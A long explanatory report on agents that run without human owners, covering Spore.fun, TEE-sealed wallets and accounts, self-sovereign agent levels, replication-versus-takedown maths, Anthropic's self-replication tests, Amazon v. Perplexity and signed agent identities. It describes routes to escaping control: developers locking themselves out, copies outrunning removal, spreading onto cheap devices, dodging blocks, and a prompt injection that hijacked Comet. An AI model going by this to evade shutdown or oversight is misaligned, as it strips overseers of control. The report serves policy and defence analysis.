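The tokens were "meme coins", which people buy mainly in the hope that the price will rise. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), a successful agent could have two children, and holders of its token voted on the children's characteristics.

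### One survivor out of fourteen

Hu and Rong followed the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent (16,268 of them replies), traced the agents' transactions on Solana, and interviewed the developers twice.

The original agent had 13 descendants: two in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By May 2025 only the original was still running. Its wallet held about $114,000 and its token had a market value of $1.1 million.

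Much of the trouble came from "snipers", traders and bots that watched the parents' public wallets and bought up each new token as soon as it appeared, leaving little for anyone else. The developers, rather than the agents, dealt with this problem. They hurriedly wrote a patch that spread the money over seven possible launches, and later a second one that abandoned any launch with suspicious early buying. Hu and Rong consider these patches crucial to the later generations, so the agents needed much more human help than the rules implied.

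The agents also behaved in ways nobody had planned. Two of them, Adam and Eve, started from identical settings, but when a developer suggested letting the community help design their offspring, Adam rejected the idea and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to what each had stored in memory from its conversations. Trolls exploited this memory by repeating an insult until an agent began to repeat it too.

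Outside companies had power over the agents as well. X capped the number of posts per day and required a phone number from accounts that used its developer interface. In April 2025 it introduced a ban on "inauthentic" accounts, which gave it grounds to suspend agents like these. The developers also had a kill switch that let them end any agent at will. Spore.fun therefore had operators throughout, although they had promised not to interfere.

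### Sealed hardware and what it hides

Whoever administers an ordinary computer can read and change anything in its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor where neither the operating system nor the machine's owner can see or alter a running program. The processor can also issue a signed statement identifying the program, so outsiders can check that nobody has swapped it. Chip companies developed the technology for customers who wanted to process confidential data on somebody else's machines.

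An agent can use a TEE to keep control of its money. The program generates the secret key to its wallet inside the protected area and never releases it. Since only the holder of the key can spend that money, the people who started the agent can't take the money back.

Giving up access to an account with an ordinary company is harder, because the company usually offers a way to recover a lost password. Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free* describes how one group of developers locked themselves out of their agent's Twitter account. The program chose the password inside the TEE. The developers also made sure the account had no phone number and its email address had no recovery option, since they could otherwise have reset the password.

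A deployer can therefore intervene only if the program they sealed in allows it. A program with a kill switch, like Spore.fun's, leaves the deployer in charge. Without a kill switch or similar provision, nobody, not even the deployer, can extract the agent's keys, inspect its state or sign in its place, as *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) points out.

A TEE protects a program against reading and tampering, but not against a power cut. The owner of the machine can still turn it off or disconnect it. What the host loses is the ability to see what the agent does, and with it most of the reasons it might have for turning that particular customer off. The agent also needs money for rent. Hu and Fangting describe an agent that runs out as bankrupt rather than dead, because anyone who later tops up its wallet can revive it. (That assumes somebody has kept a working copy of the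 program and its data.)

### Four levels of independence

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what an agent would need to keep going without any human sponsor. Their definition has four properties:

- **Operational independence:** the agent works without people supervising it in real time.
- **Resource autonomy:** it obtains and spends enough money to keep running.
- **Persistence:** it can move or copy itself, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
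- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its methods and tools when conditions change.

An agent acquires these properties over four levels. Qu and colleagues name the chokepoints at the first two levels, and those at the other two follow from what they say the agents still need.

| Level | What the agent can newly do | Chokepoint that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with tools | The sponsor, who can stop the program or cancel its accounts |
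| 2. Self-funding | Earn and spend its own money | The host or account it runs on, whatever its bank balance |
| 3. Replicating | Set up copies on other machines | Anything all the copies share, such as one source of income or one closed model |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Change its methods when something blocks it | No single party, only suppliers and customers acting together |

Spore.fun's agents had some features of the second and third levels, since they paid rent and produced offspring. But they all relied on the same computing network, social network and way of raising money. Qu and colleagues similarly criticize such projects because most depend on issuing meme coins, so one change in a platform's rules could ruin them.

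Each copy might have its own wallet, share one with the developer, or have its own and pay the developer part of any surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers have more reason to build them. A developer who shares the wallet can cut off the copies' money by emptying it. Regular payments to a developer would also give investigators someone to look for.

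### When an agent covers its costs

An agent reaches the second level when it breaks even:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is its expected revenue over some period. Its costs over the same period come from, in order, running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, paying transaction fees, and wasting work on failed attempts.

Freelance work is a reasonable test. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the results with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. According to Scale AI, the median project pays $200 and takes a professional about 11.5 hours.

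Qu and colleagues cite an automation rate of 2.5% as evidence that agents cannot yet support themselves. That was the best score when the index began in October 2025. By July 2026, three months after their paper appeared, the best score was 16.1%, more than six times the one they cited. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5 achieved it, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Developers have released stronger models since July, so the rate has probably risen again.

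Suppose an agent spends $22 on each attempt at a $200 project: $12 on the model, $3 on tools, $2 on computers, $1 on fees and $4 on wasted work. (These costs are invented.) If clients pay only for professional-quality work, the expected revenue per attempt is the automation rate times $200.

| Automation rate | Expected revenue per attempt | Profit or loss after $22 of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $5.00 | −$17.00 |
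| 8.3% | $16.60 | −$5.40 |
| 16.1% | $32.20 | +$10.20 |

On these figures the agent breaks even at 11%, which the best models passed somewhere between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

This example is too favorable to the agent, though. The agent would disappoint about five clients in six, and few marketplaces would keep sending work to a freelancer with that record. The projects it can complete may pay less than the median, and competition from other agents would push prices down. It would also have to find the clients. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the index's tasks are well defined and self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that agents could do the whole job of a professional.

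Fable 5 is also a closed model, so an agent that broke even using it would still depend on Anthropic. Open-weight models may have reached the same score by now.

### What agents have actually earned

Reports of real earnings are scarcer and harder to interpret. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that, according to its builder, published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also put the cost of running the open-weight model MiniMax M2.5 at roughly a dollar an hour. At that rate, running it continuously for a week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 for everything else.

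Larger sums have come from patrons and speculators. Hu and Rong describe Terminal of Truths, a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey began as performance art. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and a token linked to it briefly had a paper value of $1 billion in December 2024. The money in the surviving Spore.fun agent's wallet also depended on interest in its token. This seems to be the general pattern. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a review of AI agents on blockchains, concludes that agents seeking the highest returns turn to token speculation rather than useful services. Most tokens for individual applications in its sample had a total value below $1 million.

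In *OpenLife* (2026), researchers left agents to keep themselves going on the open internet. Mass posting drew little response, one reader dismissed it as "slop", and the agents found that ways of earning money were blocked.

None of these works compares an agent's full income with its full costs over a long period, and Qu and colleagues criticize the lack of a benchmark that measures both. A few agents may have covered their costs for a while, but the evidence doesn't show that any could do so indefinitely from useful work.

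Qu and colleagues reply that an agent needs to be profitable only at a narrow task, or only some of the time. This is a good reply, because an agent that costs a few dollars a day to run could cover that without being able to do a whole job. They also warn that an agent told only to maximise revenue may drift into spam or fraud if those pay better than honest work. Such an agent can't be imprisoned and has no owner whose reputation could suffer, so the deterrents that work on owners would have little effect on it.

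### When copies outlast removal

The third level has its own condition:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which each copy successfully starts new ones, and λ_takedown is the rate at which hosts and others remove existing ones. If both rates stay constant, the expected number of copies after t days is

N(t) = N₀ × e^((λ_spawn − λ_takedown) × t)

where N₀ is the starting number. Take ten copies, each of which starts a new one every ten days on average, so that λ_spawn is 0.1 a day. If a copy lasts 20 days on average, λ_takedown is 0.05 and there will be about 45 copies after a month. If hosts find and remove a copy within five days on average, λ_takedown is 0.2 and the expected number after a month is less than one.

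For an agent that pays its way, the two conditions are connected. A new copy costs some amount K to set up, and the money has to come from the surplus of the existing ones. If each copy spends its whole surplus on copying, then

λ_spawn = (E[R] − C_op) / K

where C_op is the total of the costs listed earlier. An agent that only just breaks even has no surplus and can't replicate at all. With K at $100 and copies lasting 20 days, each copy needs a surplus of more than $5 a day for the group to grow. If copies last five days, it needs more than $20. So operators wouldn't have to find every copy. Services could also raise K by making accounts harder to open, or reduce revenue by refusing the agents' business.

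Even when the condition holds, a small group can die out by chance. If each copy's fate is independent of the others', the chance that N₀ copies and all their descendants eventually disappear is (λ_takedown/λ_spawn)^N₀. With a takedown rate of 0.05 and a spawn rate of 0.1, that chance is 50% for a single copy and about 3% for five. In practice, their fates wouldn't be independent. If every copy used the same closed model, for example, its developer could stop them all at once.

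Spore.fun failed this test even though nobody made much effort to shut it down. All thirteen descendants disappeared, mostly because of market pressure.

Some people argue that cloud companies, platforms and governments will prevent self-sovereign agents. Qu and colleagues answer that such control "affects prevalence, not existence". That may be true, but prevalence matters a great deal to a boundary around a market, because a handful of agents that nobody can remove is unlikely to set off a flash crash. The paper argues more convincingly that rare things can still do serious damage, as early computer viruses did. That argument applies to harms that one capable agent could cause alone.

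### Anthropic's replication tests

Software that takes over other people's machines doesn't need to earn money, because it doesn't pay for computing. In October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests of whether AI models could spread this way, and concluded that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices such as TV boxes. Nobody could shut such a program down from one central point.

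The tests measured several abilities separately. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In a simulated network of eight machines, the open-weight GLM-5.2 completed the whole copying sequence and reached all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model tested completed the sequence. Smaller models could do individual steps but couldn't combine them, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*.

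That left the main claim unproven. GLM-5.2 is much too large for a TV box, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes. The forecast depends on small models continuing to improve at their past rate. At that rate, Zhou and Freeman expected one to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, though they called this a rough estimate.

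Critics objected that the tests were too simple to support the warning. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". Anthropic's software had started the programs, its instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no login. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register's Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for such thresholds.

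The point about logins is strong, and Zhou and Freeman themselves treat their success rate as an upper limit on real-world success. The complaint about instructions is weaker, since a malicious person could give a model the same ones. The tests are decent evidence that models are acquiring the separate skills, but they show little about how far a program would get against devices with working security.

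Low speed would limit the damage at first. A 26-billion-parameter model spread over 15 TV boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. At the $1.10 per million tokens that MiniMax M2.5 cost earlier in 2026, a day's output would be worth about four cents. Zhou and Freeman also expect the number of copies to take days to double. If it doubled every three days when nobody removed any copies, λ_spawn would be about 0.23 a day, and defenders could stop the growth by cleaning each device within about four days on average. Cleaning them that quickly might still be difficult, because many owners of cheap TV boxes never update them.

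### Responsibility without an owner

Someone may still be responsible for an agent with no owner in charge. Qu and colleagues suggest that courts could treat such an agent as a legal entity for limited purposes, so that it could be fined, carry insurance and have its funds frozen. To avoid shielding people, they would still hold liable anyone who materially enables or benefits from the agent's deployment. That would cover a developer who takes a share of the earnings, but not one who released the agent anonymously and took nothing.

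Another approach is to require every agent to have a human owner. Hu and Fangting explore this through a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, under which each agent on a blockchain must name an owner and an heir. They then look for ways to defeat it. False death certificates let thieves inherit other people's agents, so the standard's defenders add stricter checks. In the last round, an agent hires people to pass the identity checks and names a fictitious person as its heir. Each improvement in the checks also makes a false identity more valuable. The exercise identifies a weakness in any rule that depends on telling people from software, though it isn't evidence of what agents can do.

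Hu and Fangting expect control over such agents to shift to the points where they interact with everyone else. Websites could stop listing the agents, and issuers of stablecoins (cryptocurrencies with a price tied to the dollar) could freeze their balances. An agent could avoid the issuers by holding a currency that nobody can freeze, but it would then need suppliers that accept that currency. Qu and colleagues already list some, including OpenRouter for access to models, and some sellers of computing don't ask for identification.

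## Amazon v. Perplexity: a platform tries to keep an outside agent out

Even an agent with no owner needs shops, websites and other services, and each of these can try to refuse it. Amazon, which has far more money, engineers and lawyers than most websites, has tried to keep out an agent that another company runs. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser includes an assistant that shops from customers' own Amazon accounts. In August 2026 an appeals court held that Amazon probably can't use America's main anti-hacking law to stop the assistant.

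### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity launched the browser, Comet, in July 2025 and made it free in October. It works much like Google's Chrome but has an optional agent called the Assistant. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and four other organisations explained the system to the appeals court in a brief supporting Perplexity, McSherry, Noble and Crocker's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026). The judges relied on this account. A purchase goes roughly as follows:

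1. The user logs in to Amazon through Comet. Amazon sends the browser a cookie, a string of characters that identifies the user on later visits. Comet keeps the password on the user's computer.
2. The user tells the Assistant what to buy.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. A model on those servers chooses the next step and sends back an instruction, such as to click a button.
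5. The Assistant follows the instruction in the browser, which sends the resulting request to Amazon along with the cookie.

The last three steps repeat until the Assistant finishes. Perplexity can see the screenshots and could stop the agent at any point, so it is an operator. Amazon is only a counterparty, and the traffic reaching its servers looks like a logged-in customer's browser activity.

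Browsers also send websites a "user-agent string", a short label that identifies the software. Comet sent the same string as Chrome. Amazon wanted a separate label whenever the Assistant was acting. That label would also have let Amazon block the Assistant (SCC Online, *AI assistant or user?*, 2026), so Perplexity had an obvious reason to refuse.

Educated Guesswork's technical analysis, *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, explains that the browsers Vivaldi and Brave also often borrow Chrome's label, because some sites disable features for software they don't recognise. Amazon replied that other browsers with built-in agents use distinct labels, according to PPC Land (2026).

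### From the first warning to the injunction

The dispute began before Comet existed. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few of its own Amazon accounts in November 2024. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's agent operating in the store and told Perplexity that agents must identify themselves. After further warnings in September and the formal letter on 31 October, Amazon sued on 4 November. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Perplexity called the legal threats "bullying".

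Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 and a similar Californian law. To win under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information from it, and that this caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". This distinction came from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that users' consent was not enough once Facebook had told the company to stay out. Chesney counted the hours Amazon's staff spent blocking Comet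 towards the $5,000 threshold.

The order barred Perplexity's agents from password-protected parts of Amazon and required Perplexity to destroy the customer data the agents had collected. Comet could still use the rest of the web. Perplexity asked that Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's possible losses, but Chesney required none.

The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

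### Who enters Amazon's computers?

At the June hearing, much of the argument was about whether Perplexity or its user was accessing Amazon. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to go in, Stockopedia reported. Amazon's lawyer argued that the user could not be acting alone, because the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity's servers. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout.

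The court ruled for Perplexity on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith's opinion for the three judges runs in four steps:

- The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, so it cannot be the one that accesses Amazon.
- Under a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, *Van Buren v. United States*, access means entering a computer system or a part of one.
- Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not, by itself, amount to entering.
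- The user is therefore the one who enters, with the Assistant's help.

Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The same CFAA wording applies in civil and criminal cases, so Amazon's reading could have exposed shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity access Amazon's computers.

The judges thought *Power Ventures* did not settle the matter because that case had mostly concerned permission. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that Power Ventures' own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook, whereas Comet's requests pass through the user's computer.

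The claim under California law failed for the same reason. This part of the ruling seems less secure than the rest, because the state law also covers a person who causes access, and Perplexity's instructions help cause each click.

Educated Guesswork shows why the route a request takes is an imperfect test of responsibility. A browser company could send instructions unrelated to what the user asked for, and the traffic would still come from the user's computer. The judges left some such cases open. According to Cooley, the result might differ if the agent had more autonomy, the company controlled its agent more tightly, or the system contacted the website directly.

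The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents use. A developer therefore faces greater legal risk if its agent's browser runs in the developer's data centre than if the agent clicks the same buttons from a customer's laptop. That gives developers a reason to move part of their agents onto users' machines.

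### What the court left open

The ruling concerns only the meaning of "access" in the two hacking laws, on the evidence so far, and the court wrote that it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The court ruled at an early stage of the case, so it assessed Amazon's chances of winning and did not reach a final verdict.

Amazon can still bring other claims, such as breach of contract or interference with its property. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, cites a precedent that favors websites. LinkedIn lost an important CFAA ruling against hiQ, which had copied public profiles, but then won on its user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Amazon has also been strengthening its own contracts, and since March 2026 its agreement with sellers has required automated software to identify itself.

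On 18 August Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had then taken an amended complaint to the trial court, alleging that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something it had told the appeal judges. If the alleged contradiction concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, it could matter a great deal, because the appeal ruling depends on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's.

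### The shopper's choice and the shop's risks

Perplexity's side of the argument rests on the principle that people may choose their own software. A browser is supposed to work for its user, who can already use it to translate a page, enlarge the text or hide ads without the site's permission. Educated Guesswork warns that if a site can ban agents through its terms of use, it could ban ad blockers the same way and sue their makers.

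The dispute is also about competition. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and charges sellers to place their products high in its search results. An outside agent can ignore those placements and rank products by what the customer wants. In its appeal, Perplexity accused Amazon of stifling competition to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

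Amazon's most serious argument is about security. Language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from other text they read, so an agent can end up following instructions on a malicious page. Brave, a rival browser company, demonstrated this on Comet. When a user asked for a summary of a Reddit page, instructions planted there led the agent to give an attacker access to the user's Perplexity account and email. A similar attack might make an agent buy things or post fake reviews on Amazon. Educated Guesswork accepts the danger but notes that ordinary browser flaws can be just as bad, and questions whether security alone explains the lawsuit.

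Amazon also has a financial interest in knowing which visitors are human. Advertisers don't want to pay to show ads to software, so Amazon has to filter out agent traffic before it bills them, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Amazon's advertising revenue was $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Amazon also complained that Comet might miss the best price and didn't offer to add items to a delivery already on its way.

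The judges found the evidence of harm weak. They reasoned that customers who chose to use the Assistant would blame it for a bad purchase, and said that Amazon had offered little evidence of the security risk. Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

On this evidence Perplexity has the better case, at least when willing customers are buying ordinary goods. But a rule that stops Amazon from excluding a useful rival could also stop a smaller site from excluding a harmful agent built the same way. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, describes this trade-off in comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Website owners need a right to keep out attackers, but they will also claim it against visitors who do them no harm.

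### Legal refusal and technical refusal

A website can refuse an agent legally, by getting a court to order somebody to stop or to pay damages, or technically, by recognising the agent's requests and not answering them. The ruling removed Amazon's quickest legal remedy, but it does not require Amazon to serve Comet.

| What Amazon can try | Position after the appeal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
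| Hacking claims against Perplexity | Unlikely to succeed on the evidence the judges saw | The user is the one who accesses Amazon |
| Contract or property claims against Perplexity | Still open | Slow, and largely untried against agents |
| Terms of service against customers | Still enforceable | Amazon would be punishing people who buy from it |
| Technical blocking | Still allowed | Amazon has to recognise the agent |

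The little evidence on technical blocking is discouraging. According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, Amazon contacted Perplexity about the agent on 4 August 2025 and put up a barrier on 19 August. Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it within 24 hours. If Amazon took 15 days to build each barrier and each one lasted a day, it would keep the agent out for 1 day in 16, or about 6% of the time.

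This is only one episode, and the account is Amazon's. Amazon spent some of those 15 days talking to Perplexity, and it could presumably respond faster with practice. It also detected the agent despite the Chrome label. Amazon apparently still thinks blocking is worthwhile, since Constantin reports that it has also blocked Muse, an AI product from Meta.

Blocking works best against companies that label their agents honestly, and these are probably not the companies a website most needs to keep out. A site could instead admit only software that proves its identity cryptographically, but it would then turn away some legitimate visitors.

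The two kinds of refusal are much stronger together. If the injunction had taken effect, a simple barrier might have been enough, because Perplexity would have risked punishment for releasing software to defeat it. Without a court order, the barrier has to keep the agent out by itself.

In the condition for leaving a boundary, V > M + C + H, C should therefore count only the lost counterparties whose refusals work. The owner in the earlier invented example stayed inside because leaving would gain $5,000 a month but cost $5,500, including $3,000 for C. If the refusals worked only half the time, C would fall to $1,500 and the total cost to $4,000, so the owner would leave. The refusals would have to work more than five-sixths of the time to keep this owner inside.

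### The same assistant with no company behind it

Perplexity's servers choose each of Comet's clicks, but Educated Guesswork notes that the company could have supplied a less powerful model to run on the user's computer instead. The Assistant would then keep shopping even if its connection to Perplexity's servers were cut. Amazon's argument at the hearing would no longer apply, though Amazon would probably be just as unhappy.

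Perplexity would keep some control even then, because it could change the model or its instructions through software updates. A shopper could instead download an open-weight model and a free harness and connect them to an ordinary browser. Buying a named product is a fairly short task, so a small model might manage it. No company would receive screenshots or send instructions, so the argument that the user is the one accessing Amazon would be even stronger than it was for Comet.

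Amazon would have no equivalent of Perplexity to warn, negotiate with or sue. It could pursue the people who published the harness, but they would be less directly involved in each purchase than Perplexity was, and an injunction against them would not remove copies from users' computers.

Amazon could still warn customers, or limit or close their accounts, whatever models their agents use and wherever those agents run. The court noted that its ruling doesn't affect Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. Shoppers usually have to give a payment card and a delivery address, so Amazon often has a good idea of who the customer is even when it can't identify the software. Honest shoppers value their accounts and might give up the agent to keep them.

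Sites that offer free accounts without checking identity have much less to threaten people with. The court's reasoning also leaves a gap for agents that nobody directs, as Spore.fun's were meant to be. If an agent is only a tool, some person or company must be accessing the site through it, but it may have no user instructing it. A court might then look to whoever released the agent, if anyone could find them.

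## Signed agents: services that admit only software they can identify

The Ninth Circuit's ruling leaves Amazon free to block Comet, but Amazon has to recognise Comet first. Other websites have the same problem. Anyone can copy a browser's label, as Perplexity did with Chrome's, and cloud companies keep reassigning network addresses among their customers. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, lets honest agents prove where they come from, so a service can admit the ones it knows. The service doesn't need help from whoever runs the model, so the same check works for an agent on a closed model and for one on a hobbyist's computer.

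### How an agent signs a request

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for websites, published the proposal in May 2025. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. The proposal uses private and public keys the same way a signed A2A card does.

1. The agent's operator publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed address on a web domain that the operator controls.
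2. Before each request, the agent's software lists the parts of the request that the signature will cover. These must include the website's domain (or the full address of the page) and the address of the directory. The software adds the time of signing, an expiry time and a code that identifies the key.
3. It computes a signature from all this with the private key and attaches it to the request.
4. The website reads the directory's address from the request and downloads the public keys, unless it already has a recent copy.
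5. It picks the key that matches the code and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered a covered part or if the signature has expired.
6. The website decides what to do with the request.

An invented request for a hotel's page, with a shortened key code and signature, would look like this:

```http
GET /hotels/seaview HTTP/1.1
Host: reviews.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
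Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
  created=1700000000;expires=1700000060;
  keyid="ba3e64";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:YWJjZA==:
```

This signature covers the website's domain but not the page, so anyone who obtains a copy of the request can reuse the signature on any page of the site until it expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). An agent can reduce this risk by also signing the page address and the contents, but this is optional.

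Theft of the private key is a bigger problem, because the draft has no way to revoke a key. The operator can only remove the matching public key from the directory, and websites may go on accepting the stolen key until they next refresh their copies of the directory. The draft's sample directory lets websites keep a copy for a day.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key listed at a particular web address signed the covered parts of the request. Whoever controls that address is therefore vouching for the agent. The website can recognise the same party when it returns, limit how often it sends requests, or block it.

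Meunier and Major state that a signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether it is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. It doesn't identify the model either, so an operator could replace Claude with a downloaded model trained not to refuse requests and keep signing with the same key. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity, so a signature doesn't even show that a language model is involved.

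The owner of a self-hosted agent can sign its requests as easily as a large company can. Signing requires only some software and a domain, which costs roughly $10 a year. If a website blocks that domain, the owner can buy another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them.

How much a block deters an owner depends on the cost of starting again. In the earlier condition for delegating a forbidden job, B was what the owner would lose if operators closed an account. For a signed identity, it is roughly

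B = d + w × r

where d is the price of a new domain, w is the number of days before a newcomer gets full access, and r is what that access earns per day. Suppose d is $10 and r is $50. If a website treats newcomers like everyone else, w is zero and a block costs the owner $10. If newcomers must wait 30 days, it costs $1,510. The same wait costs an honest newcomer just as much, though.

### Who signs, and who keeps the lists

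Few agents signed their requests at first. Of the 30 that Staufer and colleagues studied, only ChatGPT Agent did. Seven published stable labels and network addresses that websites could check, while six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers.

Others have since followed. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs its browser traffic, and that Google signs some of its agent's requests but advises websites to keep relying mainly on older checks. It also reports that Meta began signing some of its Muse agent's requests around 12 October 2026, but that few were signed by the end of the month. Visa and Mastercard have built agent payment systems on the same foundation. In August, Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* described the system as in production but "still niche on the open web".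 A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the draft on 1 September and has not finished it.

A website that can check signatures still has to decide which signers to trust. It could compile its own list, but most sites would probably rather borrow one, and Cloudflare's has the widest reach. More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare's network, according to *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker's July 2026 announcement of the company's new rules. Cloudflare blocks unlisted bots by default. Since 15 September, websites that newly join the network also block all agents by default on pages with ads, including listed ones. Website owners can change these settings.

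According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, an agent must identify itself reliably, by a signature or an older method, to get on the list. It must also behave well, which includes keeping to a reasonable rate of requests and obeying each site's published instructions for bots. Cloudflare removes agents that break the rules. None of the conditions concerns the model or its safeguards. Laxman's *BotBase for Operators* reports that applications have grown about sevenfold since 2023 and that operators complained the process was a "black box". In August 2026 Cloudflare automated most of the review and began telling rejected applicants why they were rejected.

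*Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how websites treat agents that announce themselves. In September 2026, the researchers sent two openly labelled programs to the home pages of 555 merchants. Neither program could read the page at 105 of them (18.9%). The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retailers and 43% for travel companies, though the sample included only 35 travel companies. The researchers identified the blocking service at 91 of the sites that turned a program away, and a single service was responsible at 61 of those.

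They also examined four large merchants more closely. Three refused the labelled programs, but an AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser, where it looked like a customer, could read all three sites. The sample is small, and the labelled programs were unknown to the merchants and didn't sign their requests. An agent on a recognised list would presumably do better, but until that happens, operators have little reason to identify their agents.

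### Unsigned visitors may be people

A public website can't refuse every unsigned request, because people's browsers don't sign theirs. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature doesn't show whether the visitor is a person or a program.

Websites can instead look for clues that agents leave by accident. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared the traffic of six web agents with human browsing. 89% of the time, one agent, Browser Use, broke a rule about how browsers describe their requests. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also left signs of automation, but another agent, Skyvern, looked much like a real browser. These clues are useful for now, but an owner who controls the harness can remove them once they are known.

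Signing is more useful where only software is supposed to call. The operator of an MCP server could reject every unsigned request without turning away any people. An agent refused there might still try the company's public website, so the company would also need to limit what any visitor can do. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers, recommends checking the signature and the user's permission when an agent presents them, and limiting important actions no matter who seems to be asking. The limits might include a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer and a way to undo the action.

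### How email receivers set conditions

Email shows what a few large receivers can achieve without controlling the senders. Anyone can run a mail server and put any return address on a message. Three standards make forgery harder. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM adds a signature that receivers check against a public key, much as in Web Bot Auth. DMARC ties these checks to the address the reader sees and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject mail that fails.

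Since February 2024, Google has required all three from anyone who sends more than about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must also keep spam complaints below 0.3% and let people leave marketing lists with one click. Smaller senders need only SPF or DKIM. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time.

Google later reported that Gmail users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion in 2024. These figures measure compliance better than safety, because a spammer can buy a domain and sign every message. The limit on complaints deals with behaviour, which a signature can't show. Even so, two companies got senders around the world to change their systems by making delivery depend on those changes.

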